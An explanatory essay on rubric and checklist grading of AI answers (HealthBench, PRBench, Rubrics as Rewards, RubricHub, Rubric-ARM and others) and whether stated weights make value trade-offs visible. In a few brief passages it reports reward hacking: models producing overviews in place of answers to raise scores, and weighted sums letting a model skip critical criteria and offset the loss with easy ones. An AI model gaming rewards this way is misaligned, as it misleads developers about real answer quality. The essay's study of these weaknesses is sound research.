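# Rubrics and checklists for grading AI answers, and whether they make the weighting of values visible

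## What a rubric is and how it produces a score

A rubric is a list of written criteria for grading a piece of work. The word comes from education, where a rubric tells markers which aspects of an answer to assess and what strong and weak work looks like on each. Since 2024, developers of large language models have increasingly used rubrics to grade their models' answers and to train the models on those grades. They usually write a separate rubric for each prompt, so a question about a fever and a request for a wedding speech get different criteria. They often also give each criterion a number that shows how important it is.

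Those numbers set a trade-off between values. A complete medical answer is rarely short, and one that mentions every danger may frighten someone who has no reason to worry. Giving five points for accuracy and two for brevity assigns each a weight, whereas in earlier methods graders made the trade-off implicitly when they judged which answer was better overall. Researchers disagree about how much this changes. Some think anyone can now read the weighting of values and contest it. Others think the weighting has only moved to the writing of the rubric (a job developers often give to a model), to the model that applies it, or to training. A third group thinks a single overall judgment was better to begin with.

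### Grading and training without a rubric

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a toddler with a fever, and the chatbot produces two answers. Answer A names the signs that call for urgent care and gives the correct dose of a fever medicine, but it is long and raises many alarming possibilities that nothing in the question supports. Answer B names the same signs in a few calm sentences but leaves out the dose.

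The traditional way to learn from this case is to ask someone which answer is better. The chosen and rejected answers form a preference pair. Developers collect many such pairs and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for the sort of answer that people tended to choose. Alternatively, they skip this training and prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the judge. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an introductory essay by Wolfe, describes two common ways to set this up. In pairwise scoring, the judge sees two answers and picks one. Pointwise scoring has it mark a single answer, say from 1 to 5. Such judges cost far less than human raters and agree with them well in many settings, but Wolfe lists several biases, including a tendency to favor long answers and answers that the judge itself wrote.

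In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward model or a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can do the scoring by comparing the result with a known solution or by running tests. It can't score an answer to a question about a feverish child that way. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and used it to train a model on mathematics problems. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. Because only differences within the group matter, the training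 signal is zero when all the answers get the same reward, as *RePO* (2025), a later proposal for improving on GRPO, points out.

Suppose the person who compared the two fever answers preferred B. Nobody looking at the training data later can tell whether B won because it was short, because it was calm, or because the person failed to notice the missing dose. Wolfe makes this complaint about preference data in general. He argues that a single label covers several dimensions of quality, and that developers lose fine control because the preferences exist only in aggregate, spread over a large dataset. A reward model fitted to such labels has the same problem. *The Rules of the Game*, a May 2026 survey by Liu, Jin and colleagues that has not been peer-reviewed, compares such a model to a black-box scorer, with its notion of quality encoded in its parameters.

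The same label also hides why people disagree. If ten parents compare the answers and seven choose B, the other three may have wanted the dose above all else, or they may share the majority's priorities but have read carelessly. Either way, the split is 7 to 3, and a reward model fitted to it will give B the higher number.

### What a rubric contains

Liu and colleagues define a rubric as a set of items, each with a description in ordinary language and a weight. The items are the criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, another survey in preprint, ask for somewhat more: explicit wording, a stated relation between the criteria, division into independent units, and verdicts that a second grader could reproduce. They set this against holistic judgment, which means one overall verdict on an answer without scores for separate criteria. (Teachers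 do speak of "holistic rubrics", which yield a single mark. Chen and colleagues treat those as a precursor.)

A rubric in this sense also differs from a constitution, the fixed set of principles that some developers apply to every prompt. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe a constitution as a prior distribution over criteria, before the prompt is known, and a rubric for a particular prompt as a draw from that distribution after it has been updated on the prompt. They offer this mainly as a notation for sorting methods, but it also shows that a developer can hold general principles constant and still get very different weightings from one prompt to the next.

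A checklist is a rubric whose criteria are all yes-or-no questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Does the text contain 3 commas?" and defines an answer as acceptable if and only if it earns a yes on every question. Under that standard, weights would make no difference, because a single no makes the answer unacceptable, however minor the question. The paper's training procedure is looser and turns the checklist into a graded, weighted score. A model writes the questions and gives each an importance weight from 0 to 100. A judge then marks the answer from 0 to 100 on each question, 25 times over, and the score is the weighted average of the mean marks. Where a short program can settle a question, as with the commas, its result is also included in the average. The researchers also added one fixed item to every checklist, with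 the full weight of 100, which requires the answer to address the request without excess material and in a fitting tone. They did so because models in early experiments had sometimes produced high-level overviews instead of the answer itself. This was apparently reward hacking, which means raising the reward without making the improvement it was supposed to measure.

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), a preprint on medical answers, prompts a model to write criteria that are binary, atomic (one thing each), independent (no two measure the same thing) and specific to the conversation, and that together capture everything a physician would care about. Independence and completeness directly affect the weighting. Whatever two criteria have in common counts twice, and a requirement that nobody writes down has a weight of zero. If the fever rubric has no criterion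 about asking for the child's age, for example, an answer that asks gains no points for it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a model-written rubric with such a gap can produce a misleading reward even when the accompanying critique reads fluently.

The stated weight of a criterion is the number or label that the rubric attaches to it. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, uses points from −10 to 10. In *MatrixReward* (2026), a preprint, a model assigns whole numbers from 1 to 3, with 3 for a core requirement. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model label each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and set the numbers for those labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. Few people would guess from the labels that four Optional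 criteria together outweigh one Essential criterion.

### From verdicts to a score

In the scheme that the rest of the arithmetic here assumes, a judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and a fixed formula combines the verdicts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of (weight} \times \text{verdict) over all criteria}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

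Negative weights are penalties. They count in the numerator when the answer commits the fault, but never in the denominator, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and commits no fault scores exactly 1. HealthBench follows this rule. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a company's test of its own medical assistant, gives the rule as pseudocode, with a further step that raises negative scores to 0.

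A rubric for the parent's question might have four criteria, with positive weights that add up to 10.

| Criterion | Stated weight | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the signs that need urgent care | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives the correct dose | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Is brief | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Alarms without grounds | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Sum | | 5 | 7 |
| Score | | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Answer B wins, as the table shows. Both answers name the urgent signs, so that item, which has the largest weight in the rubric, doesn't affect the ranking. A's other points are 3 for the dose minus a penalty of 3, which leaves 0, while B gets 2 for brevity. A would win if the penalty were smaller than 1; at 0.5, for instance, A scores 0.75 and B still scores 0.7. A parent who would rather have a frightening answer with the right dose than a soothing one without it can therefore name the number she objects to and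 say how much it would have to change for A to win. She couldn't do that if she were told only that B was preferred.

Some rubrics use merits instead of penalties. Gunjal and colleagues phrase each pitfall as a merit ("The response avoids misinformation") and divide the points earned by the sum of all the weights. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* also uses a model to rewrite flaws as merits. Under this convention, the last line of the fever rubric becomes "avoids alarm without grounds", at plus 3, and the weights add up to 13. Answer A scores 8/13, or 0.62, and B scores 10/13, or 0.77. The order and the tipping point stay the same. But a third answer that is long and useless and alarms nobody would score 0 with the penalty and 3/13, about 0.23, with the merit.

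Penalties can also hide partial merit at the bottom of the scale, because a negative total is raised to 0. One example in Ravichandran and colleagues concerns a patient with hemophilia whose blood pressure keeps dropping after a joint bleed. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, takes away 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help, and gives 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The company's assistant mentioned fluids but didn't direct the user to emergency help or give a specific dose. Its total was 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, which became 0, the same score as an answer with no merit. If it had opened by telling the user to call for help, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. That one change adds 20 points, although each criterion has a weight of 10, because two criteria cover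 nearly the same behavior.

### Who does the weighing

Gunjal and colleagues use the term "explicit aggregation" for the procedure with separate verdicts and a fixed formula. In their alternative, "implicit aggregation", the judge gets the answer and the whole rubric, including the importance labels, weighs the criteria itself, and returns one mark from 1 to 10. This comes close to a holistic judgment with written instructions. Developers don't have to tune the weights by hand, which Gunjal and colleagues found difficult, and the method can cost less to run. But Liu and colleagues note that nobody can then see what each criterion contributed. If a judge using the fever rubric gives A a 6 and B a 7, readers can still see the penalty of 3 in the rubric, but they can't tell from the marks how heavily the judge counted it, or whether it counted at all.

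The terms can mislead a reader who moves between papers. *MatrixReward* uses "implicit" for a judge that returns all its verdicts in one call, as opposed to one call per criterion. Such a judge still delivers a separate verdict on each criterion, which is the very thing that implicit aggregation in the sense of Gunjal and colleagues does without. (*MatrixReward* also calls each single criterion a "rubric".)

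When developers use the score as a training signal, it becomes a rubric reward, and the model receives only the total. Suppose GRPO compares only the two fever answers. Their average score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so B gets a signal of +1 and A gets −1. With the penalty at 0.5, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.7. The gap is much narrower, but A now gets the full +1 and B gets −1. Real groups are larger (Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 answers per prompt), which reduces the effect, but a small change in a weight can still affect training out of proportion to the change in the score.

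Other procedures discard the detail even earlier. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* keeps the 40 percent of answer pairs that differ most on at least one criterion, then uses the weighted scores to label one answer in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. A person with access to the checklists can look up why one answer won, but the model is again trained only on which answer was preferred.

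### Aggregation across criteria and across people

The formula performs one kind of value aggregation: it combines several considerations, here accuracy, caution and brevity, into a single number. Another kind combines the judgments of several people. The formula doesn't help with this, because it requires a single set of weights from the outset.

Suppose three parents agree on every line of the fever rubric except the penalty for needless alarm, which one sets at 3 and the other two set at 0.5. With a penalty of 0.5, answer A ranks first, so A wins if the developer has the parents vote on the answers. If the developer averages their weights instead, the penalty is 1.33, A scores 0.67, and B wins. Both procedures are defensible, but the averaged rubric shows only the penalty of 1.33, so a reader can't tell from it that the parents disagreed or that the average reverses the ranking two of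 them would give.

Another option is to keep only the criteria people agree on. HealthBench has a Consensus subset, which Ravichandran and colleagues describe as the 3,671 of its 5,000 conversations that include at least one positive criterion physicians agreed on. Grading on the remaining criteria is more reliable, but this approach doesn't resolve the disagreements among physicians about the other criteria, and agreement among physicians doesn't show that parents would agree.

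### From the checklists of 2024 to the surveys of 2026

No single paper introduced rubrics for language models. Wolfe describes a slow transition as developers wrote increasingly detailed prompts for their judges. Chen and colleagues trace the beginnings to the period up to 2023, when evaluation still relied largely on overall judgments and single-number rewards. They say the first widely used sets of explicit principles and scoring dimensions, including Constitutional AI and the evaluation method G-Eval, appeared in that period.

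Checklists for individual prompts followed in 2024. In TICK, an evaluation method by Cook and colleagues, a language model turns an instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions. WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, also graded answers with task-specific checklists. Rule Based Rewards, by Mu and colleagues, added written rules to the training reward for safe behavior.

In 2025, HealthBench extended rubrics to thousands of medical conversations, and *Rubrics as Rewards* and the work on checklist feedback used criteria written for each prompt to train models on open-ended tasks. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists do not always improve a judge's evaluations, even though evaluation is an older use of them than training. It also found that the unhelpful items often overlapped with items that people had written, so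 the models that write checklists are not the only source of the problem. The experiments used only one dataset for comparing pairs of answers and one for direct scoring, both in English, which limits how far the findings generalize.

Several surveys of this work appeared in 2026. Liu and colleagues published theirs in May, comparing 19 methods for constructing rubrics, five of which revise the criteria while the model is in training. Chen and colleagues published theirs at the end of May and revised it in July, and Shan and Shao published theirs in August. Chen and colleagues say that 2026 began a phase in which models increasingly generate and revise the criteria for their own training. They also report that rubric quality drops substantially when models write the rubrics.

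## The case that rubrics make the weighting of values visible

People who favor rubrics tend to begin by criticizing the graders that rubrics replace. Gunjal and colleagues call preference-based reward functions opaque and offer rubrics as an interpretable substitute. *ExecRubrics* (2026), a preprint, similarly argues that the scoring of language-model judges is hard to inspect, reproduce or contest. On this view, the main merit of a rubric is that people who had no part in writing it can read a criterion, object to it and propose another. Readers can also check a stated weight against their own priorities, and when a model scores badly, its developers can see which criteria it failed.

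A large part of the appeal of rubrics is that a developer can change the grading by editing a sentence. When a reward model prefers long answers, that preference lies somewhere in its parameters, and the developer usually has to collect new comparisons and train it again. *PReMISE* (2026), another preprint, presents a method based on editing rubrics. It treats general-purpose rubrics as editable specifications and tests how a judge grades with a given rubric. Where the test exposes a failure, it edits the rubric and tests again, without changing the judge. It considers one judge with two different rubrics to be two different evaluators.

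*ExecRubrics* turns criteria into programs, so anyone who reads code can follow the rules, branches and penalties. It also warns that a badly written rule can encode a bias or reject a good answer for its unexpected wording. Making the rules readable helps people find such faults but doesn't ensure that the rules are fair.

### HealthBench

Many later systems are modeled on HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 medical conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries wrote its 48,562 criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a preprint on a Chinese medical benchmark, notes that models generated most of the conversations. The median conversation has 11 criteria, which carry positive points for things a good answer does and negative points for faults.

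A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To check it, OpenAI had physicians give their own verdicts. The preprint *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzes the 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Most cases had verdicts from two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases.

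GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a grader finds most members of a class and rarely includes non-members. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so both classes count equally. This matters here because a grader that always answered "met" would match 77 percent of the physicians' verdicts, yet its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44. The model agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, and both rates ranged from 55 to 75 percent. GPT-4.1 is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a physician on this task, though matching a physician isn't a very demanding standard here.

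The check covers only the benchmark's 34 consensus criteria, which apply across many conversations, and leaves out the thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations. It also tests only whether an answer meets a criterion, not whether a criterion worth 10 points should be worth 10 rather than 5.

*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival medical benchmark, objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent rationale for putting one element ahead of another. It derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines instead. The objection seems right, but limited. A parent who reads that urgent signs get 5 points and brevity gets 2 learns the developer's priorities but not the reasons for them, so she can disagree but has no argument to answer. Still, a critic of a reward model would have no list of priorities to object to.

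#### What outsiders have done with it

The best evidence for this view may be what other researchers have done with HealthBench's criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a preprint, used them to grade 3,474 AI-written summaries from Google's search results, which earned 38.2 percent of the available points. The criteria separate errors from omissions, which the total score does not. Of the points lost on the criteria for accuracy and completeness, 89 percent were for missing content and only 11 percent for stated errors. The summaries also directed users to care with suitable urgency in 94.9 percent of 413 emergency questions.

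Specific criteria revealed a problem that a more general one had missed. 93.4 percent of the summaries passed a criterion requiring no factually incorrect information. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had listed specific false or harmful claims that an answer should avoid, and 22.2 percent of the summaries made at least one. Google could use those items as a list of things to fix.

The researchers could also see why the rubric might be unfair to the summaries. Physicians wrote it for chatbot answers, which are somewhat longer than the summaries' average of 283 words, and longer summaries scored slightly higher. Some of the low completeness score may therefore reflect a preference for full answers over short ones, and a search company could reasonably reject that preference.

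*ClinConsensus* disputes the formula itself, because under HealthBench's weighted sum an answer can make up for missing medical substance with easy points elsewhere. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. Meeting ten earns 1/21 of full credit, eleven earns 2/21, and so on. To set the threshold, the researchers had physicians answer 285 cases and had other physicians grade the answers, which met 10.19 criteria on average. GPT-5.2 gets 52.1 percent if the score is simply the share of criteria met, and 32.9 percent with the threshold.

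This proposal is also open to objection. Physicians met only about a third of the criteria, so the rubrics may require more than a good answer needs. The loophole also seems to matter little in practice, since only about 1 percent of the answers that cleared the threshold did so without any content specific to the case. People can have these ordinary arguments about how to grade medical advice because the criteria, the formula and the results are available.

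### PRBench

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to law and finance. The researchers, at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI development, recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks with 10 to 30 criteria each, for a total of 19,356 criteria. Each criterion has a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to 10.

Before choosing a number, the expert had to pick one of six levels with written definitions. "Critically Important" covers 8 to 10 and means an answer without the element would fail to address the question adequately. "Important" covers 4 to 7, for elements that materially strengthen an answer, and "Slightly Important" covers 1 to 3. Three levels of detriment mirror these on the negative side. The definitions partly answer the objection in *GAPS*, because they give a critic who thinks an answer could do without a certain element a reason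 to reject a weight of 9.

In one of the published tasks, a user asks how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio (liquid assets divided by the cash it expects to lose in a 30-day crisis) above the legal minimum without selling assets under pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for stating the formula for the ratio and 7 for advising the bank to use borrowing arranged in advance. A treasurer who already knows the formula might well argue for swapping those numbers.

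To validate the rubrics, Akyürek and colleagues asked experts who had not written the task to mark "Agree" or "Disagree" on whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, and to give a short reason. The reviewers agreed with 93.9 percent of the criteria. This is good evidence that the criteria belong in the rubrics, but it doesn't show agreement on the weights. The treasurer could mark "Agree" on both liquidity criteria and still think the rubric gives more weight to the less important one. Reviewing criteria one at a time also doesn't show that the list is complete.

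On 101 tasks, two experts and several models graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model that Akyürek and colleagues chose as judge, o4-mini, agreed with the experts almost as closely as the experts agreed with each other (an average macro-F1 of 0.801, compared with 0.813 between the experts).

Akyürek and colleagues offer a second formula for comparing categories of criteria, which subtracts the lowest possible score from both the numerator and the denominator. In the fever rubric the lowest possible sum is −3, so answer A gets (5 + 3)/(10 + 3), or 0.62, and answer B gets 10/13, or 0.77. The answers would get the same scores if the rubric's author had written "avoids alarm without grounds" as a merit worth 3 points. With this adjustment, the score depends less on whether the author phrases a concern as a fault or as a merit.

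### Rubrics as Rewards

HealthBench and PRBench use rubrics to grade finished models. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a model in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

They began with about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, they gave a model the question and a reference answer and asked it to write 7 to 20 criteria. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. Each criterion had a short title, a one-sentence description beginning with a label, and a number. Criteria labeled Essential got 5, Important ones 3 or 4, Optional ones 1 or 2, and Pitfalls −1 or −2.

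Gunjal and colleagues did not use those numbers in training. They kept only the labels, and for explicit aggregation they used the hand-set values described earlier, which put a Pitfall (0.9) close to an Essential criterion (1.0). One of their example prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The rubric has two Essential criteria, three Important, one Optional and one Pitfall, which concerns the danger of correcting the acidity too fast. Under the model's numbers, an answer loses 1 point for the Pitfall, against 22 positive points, or under 5 percent of the score. With the training values, the Pitfall accounts for 0.9 out of 5.3, or 17 percent. A person who read only the rubric would greatly underestimate how much the reward depended on this warning.

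The wording of the Pitfalls is also a problem. The paper describes them as merits, but the prompt for writing rubrics asks for Pitfalls that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the bicarbonate example begins "Does not mention the risks ...". If a judge took that literally, an answer would earn 0.9 for leaving the warning out. Anyone recomputing the reward would have to know how the judge read the line.

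Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested explicit and implicit aggregation against a fixed list of four equally weighted general criteria and against two methods that used no rubric. In Direct-Likert, the judge rated the answer from 1 to 10. In Reference-Likert, it rated the answer by comparing it with the reference answer.

Implicit aggregation, which did best overall, achieved relative gains over Direct-Likert of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. Its lead over Reference-Likert was small but consistent. When Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench's own prompts, direct ratings produced a score of 23.9 percent on held-out conversations, compared with 31.7 percent for ratings with a reference answer and 35.9 percent for rubrics written from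 reference answers. So a reference answer without any written criteria was enough to get roughly two-thirds of the gain.

The success of implicit aggregation counts against the claim that rubrics make the weighting visible. The judge's instructions are to consider all the criteria "holistically", and no rule connects the labels to the mark. A developer could delete a criterion, run the judge again and see whether the mark changes, but the same kind of test is possible with any black box. Gunjal and colleagues consider explicit weights more interpretable but hard to tune and sometimes brittle, and they leave the choice between explicit and implicit aggregation to practitioners.

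They also tested which parts of a rubric helped. Models trained with only the Essential criteria scored 34.9 percent on HealthBench conversations, compared with 37.2 percent for the full rubric and 38.8 percent when the importance labels were removed. The additional criteria helped, but stating how important each criterion was made little difference.

### Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback

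*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, by Viswanathan and colleagues, uses a formula to weigh checklist items. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. Four smaller models first produced answers of varying quality, and the large model used these to list the ways an answer could fail, with an importance weight for each. It also judged the answers. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting pairs of chosen and rejected answers with direct preference optimization, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

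They ran several controls. One trained the small model to imitate the large model's answers, and two used existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to pick the better answer. Another had the large model rate answers on four fixed qualities, such as truthfulness. The most informative control used the large model as a judge in almost the same way as the main experiment, but without a checklist.

The paper reports that training with checklist feedback raised the model's scores, relative to those before this training, by 5.4 percent on FollowBench, 6.9 percent on InFoBench and 6.4 percent on Arena-Hard. Its InFoBench scores, 78.1 before and 84.1 after, give a gain of 7.7 percent instead. The FollowBench figure measures how often an answer satisfies every constraint in an instruction, and the InFoBench figure measures the share of requirements met. Arena-Hard compares answers to general requests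 with those of GPT-4. Training with the judge that had no checklist lowered all three scores slightly, so the checklist seems to have caused the improvement.

The item scores also make some failures easy to diagnose. In one example, the task is to translate a greeting into Spanish, and the checklist items cover whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled string in several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the string 0. A small program that the large model wrote to check the answers gave both 100. The system records the program's result separately, so a developer can see that the program was at fault.

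### Three claims in the word "legible"

When people call rubrics legible, they may mean that anyone can read the criteria, that the rubric states the weights, or that a reader can recompute the verdict from the marks on each criterion. Recomputing the verdict requires a record of those marks and a fixed rule for combining them. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), a preprint, notes that even when a judge marks the criteria separately, the way the marks are combined can remain implicit and impossible to audit. It proposes a fixed graph that sets the order in which the marks count and which failures other merits can't offset.

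| System | Readable criteria | Stated weights | Recomputable verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Yes | Yes, in points | Yes |
| PRBench | Yes, apart from a private test set | Yes, in points with defined levels | Yes |
| *Rubrics as Rewards*, explicit | Yes | Yes, but the training values differ from the numbers in the rubric | Yes |
| *Rubrics as Rewards*, implicit | Yes | Labels only | No |
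| Checklist feedback | Yes | Yes, from 0 to 100 | Yes, from the averaged marks |
| Judge without a rubric | No | No | No |

A "yes" in the last column assumes that someone has kept the judge's marks, but it doesn't mean the marks are correct. If the judge wrongly decides that an answer contains the correct dose, the recomputed score will contain the same mistake. A criterion's stated weight can also differ from its effective weight, which is how much it actually moves the score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), a preprint, finds that criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally to the reward.

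Recomputing a score also doesn't make it a good guide for training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), another preprint, points out that under a weighted sum a model can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones, which leaves room for reward hacking.

Rubrics make the weighting visible only to people who can read them. Outsiders could find the weaknesses described above because many of the rubrics in these benchmarks and training sets are public. A company that trains on private rubrics can still read and edit them, but its users are no more able to contest the weighting than they were with a reward model.

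Better benchmark scores don't establish any of the three claims. They measure a model's answers after training, while legibility concerns what a person can find out about the grading. Less legible grading can produce better scores. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the method whose verdicts nobody can recompute did best. In the work on checklists, a model trained with the Skywork reward model, which has no written criteria, beat the checklist-trained one by 55.1 to 54.6 on Arena-Hard and by 44.8 to 36.2 on AlpacaEval, another test of general requests.

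## The case that the weighting moves into the writing of the rubric

Readers of the fever rubric can see that the dose is worth 3 points and brevity 2. The rubric doesn't show who chose those numbers, whether its author thought of a criterion about the child's age and dropped it, or why the dose is one criterion rather than two. By the time a judge grades an answer, somebody has decided what counts, how finely to divide it and how much each piece weighs. The finished rubric contains only the results, so on this view the weighting happens while the rubric is being written, where readers can't easily follow it.

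This would matter less if a known person wrote every rubric, because a critic could ask her for reasons. But developers increasingly use rubric generators, which are models, or procedures combining several models, that write rubrics. The researchers who write the instructions make some of the decisions, the models make others, and others depend on the example answers and preferences the models see.

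### How RubricHub builds a rubric

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat. For each prompt, a model first gets the question, a reference answer and a list of design rules, and writes 3 to 25 criteria. It must give each criterion a whole-number weight from 0 to 10. PRBench defines each level of importance in writing for its experts, but RubricHub's instructions don't define the weights, so the model decides what makes a criterion worth 8 rather than 5.

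The design rules settle some trade-offs in advance. For medical, legal and financial questions, they require criteria on cautions, referrals to professionals or the handling of uncertainty, in line with the reference answer. They also call for criteria that reward detail and concrete examples. A sample rubric in the instructions includes conciseness but gives it only 5 points, the lowest of its five weights. A fever rubric from this generator would probably favor answer A, which is long and full of warnings.

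Li and colleagues also decided against penalties. A model they trained with positive criteria alone scored 66.2 on HealthBench, compared with 63.2 when the rubrics included penalties. They attribute the difference to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria. That is a sensible engineering reason, but the choice also changes which values count. Without the penalty for needless alarm, answer A scores 8 out of 10 and answer B scores 7. The concern about frightening parents then affects the score only if the model writing the rubric phrases it as a positive criterion.

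In the next step, a model merges rubrics from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It may combine two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing. For example, its instructions are to keep "Verify code compiles" separate from "Verify code compiles without warnings", so code that doesn't compile loses points twice. When two identical criteria have different weights, the merged rubric keeps the higher one. If one model gives brevity a 2 and another gives it a 6, the merged rubric shows only the 6.

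The last step makes the rubric harder to satisfy. The pipeline selects two answers that scored well under the earlier rubrics, and a model looks for differences between them that the current criteria miss. The model then writes stricter criteria that, ideally, only the better answer meets. The pipeline adds these to the existing criteria, so a quality gains weight when two excellent answers happen to differ on it.

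One published rubric grades answers to a patient who asks why their foot turns red when it is on the floor after ankle surgery. No criterion is worth more than 10 points, but five of them cover possible causes of the redness (circulation and gravity, pooling blood, healing tissue, weak muscles after the cast, and nerves), and these total 36 points. Calm reassurance is worth 6. Comparing the top criterion with the one for reassurance gives a ratio of 10 to 6, but explanation as a whole outweighs reassurance by 6 to 1.

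These choices also affect training. The same model scored 60.9 on HealthBench when trained with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single step, and 66.2 when trained with rubrics from the full pipeline.

### Preference labels as the test of a rubric

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) starts from pairs of answers in which the better one is already labelled. A model receives the prompt, both answers and the label, and writes criteria that explain the difference. In one example, the task is to give the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected answer is "I did not hear from you". The model writes one hard rule (use the negative form) and two principles (preserve the meaning, and keep the sentence structure).

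The same model then compares the answers again, with the rubric but without the label. The researchers keep the rubric only if the model picks the preferred answer. They use the remaining rubrics to train a smaller model that writes rubrics from the prompt alone. None of these rubrics has numerical weights, so a judge weighs the criteria implicitly when it reads them and picks a winner.

The filter makes sense as quality control, since a rubric that favors an answer people disliked may well have something wrong with it. But it also tests every rubric against the raters' unexplained judgments, the kind of judgment that rubrics were supposed to replace. Suppose the label for the fever pair favors B. A rubric that puts the correct dose first leads the judge to A, so the filter removes it, while a rubric that puts calm or brevity first is kept. The filter has the same effect whether the person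 who chose B valued its calm tone or overlooked the missing dose. And where a label records a majority's choice, the filter removes any rubric that expresses the minority's ranking.

For the medical and science questions, the labels come from reward models instead of people. The researchers generated answers with several models and used two reward models to pick the best and the worst. Two opaque models therefore determined which criteria were acceptable, even in medicine, where readable criteria are especially valuable.

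Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, build the same test into the training of the generator. Their system, Rubric-ARM, consists of a rubric generator and a judge, which they train in turns:

- While the generator stays fixed, the judge earns a reward for picking the answer that the label favors, plus a reward for going through the criteria in the proper format.
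- While the judge stays fixed, the generator writes a rubric and the judge applies it. The generator earns 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

The generator's reward doesn't depend on whether the criteria are the reasons people had for their preferences, or on whether anyone who read the criteria would endorse them. A criterion that merely correlates with popular answers can get just as much reward. Rubric-ARM, trained with this reward, averages 74.8 on a set of benchmarks for reward models, compared with 70.1 for the model from *OpenRubrics* and 58.9 for the same base model without this training. These scores are good evidence that the rubrics help a judge predict preferences, but only weak evidence that they state the priorities behind those preferences.

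### Criteria that disappear

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, a preprint from the company Handshake AI, do without preference labels. They rely on the assumption that a strong model usually writes better answers than a weak one. In their main experiments, GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics and labels each criterion Critical, Major or Minor, which the researchers convert to 5, 3 and 1 points. A judge then checks every criterion against five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much weaker model. The difference is the criterion's "strong–weak edge":

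$$\text{edge} = \text{pass rate of the strong model} - \text{pass rate of the weak model}$$

The pipeline keeps the draft with the highest average edge, then adds criteria from the other drafts and from explicit requests in the prompt. To find more criteria, one model writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets the whole rubric, and a second model, which isn't given the rubric, lists that answer's faults. Finally, the pipeline deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10 and any that, according to a model, a weak or evasive answer could satisfy.

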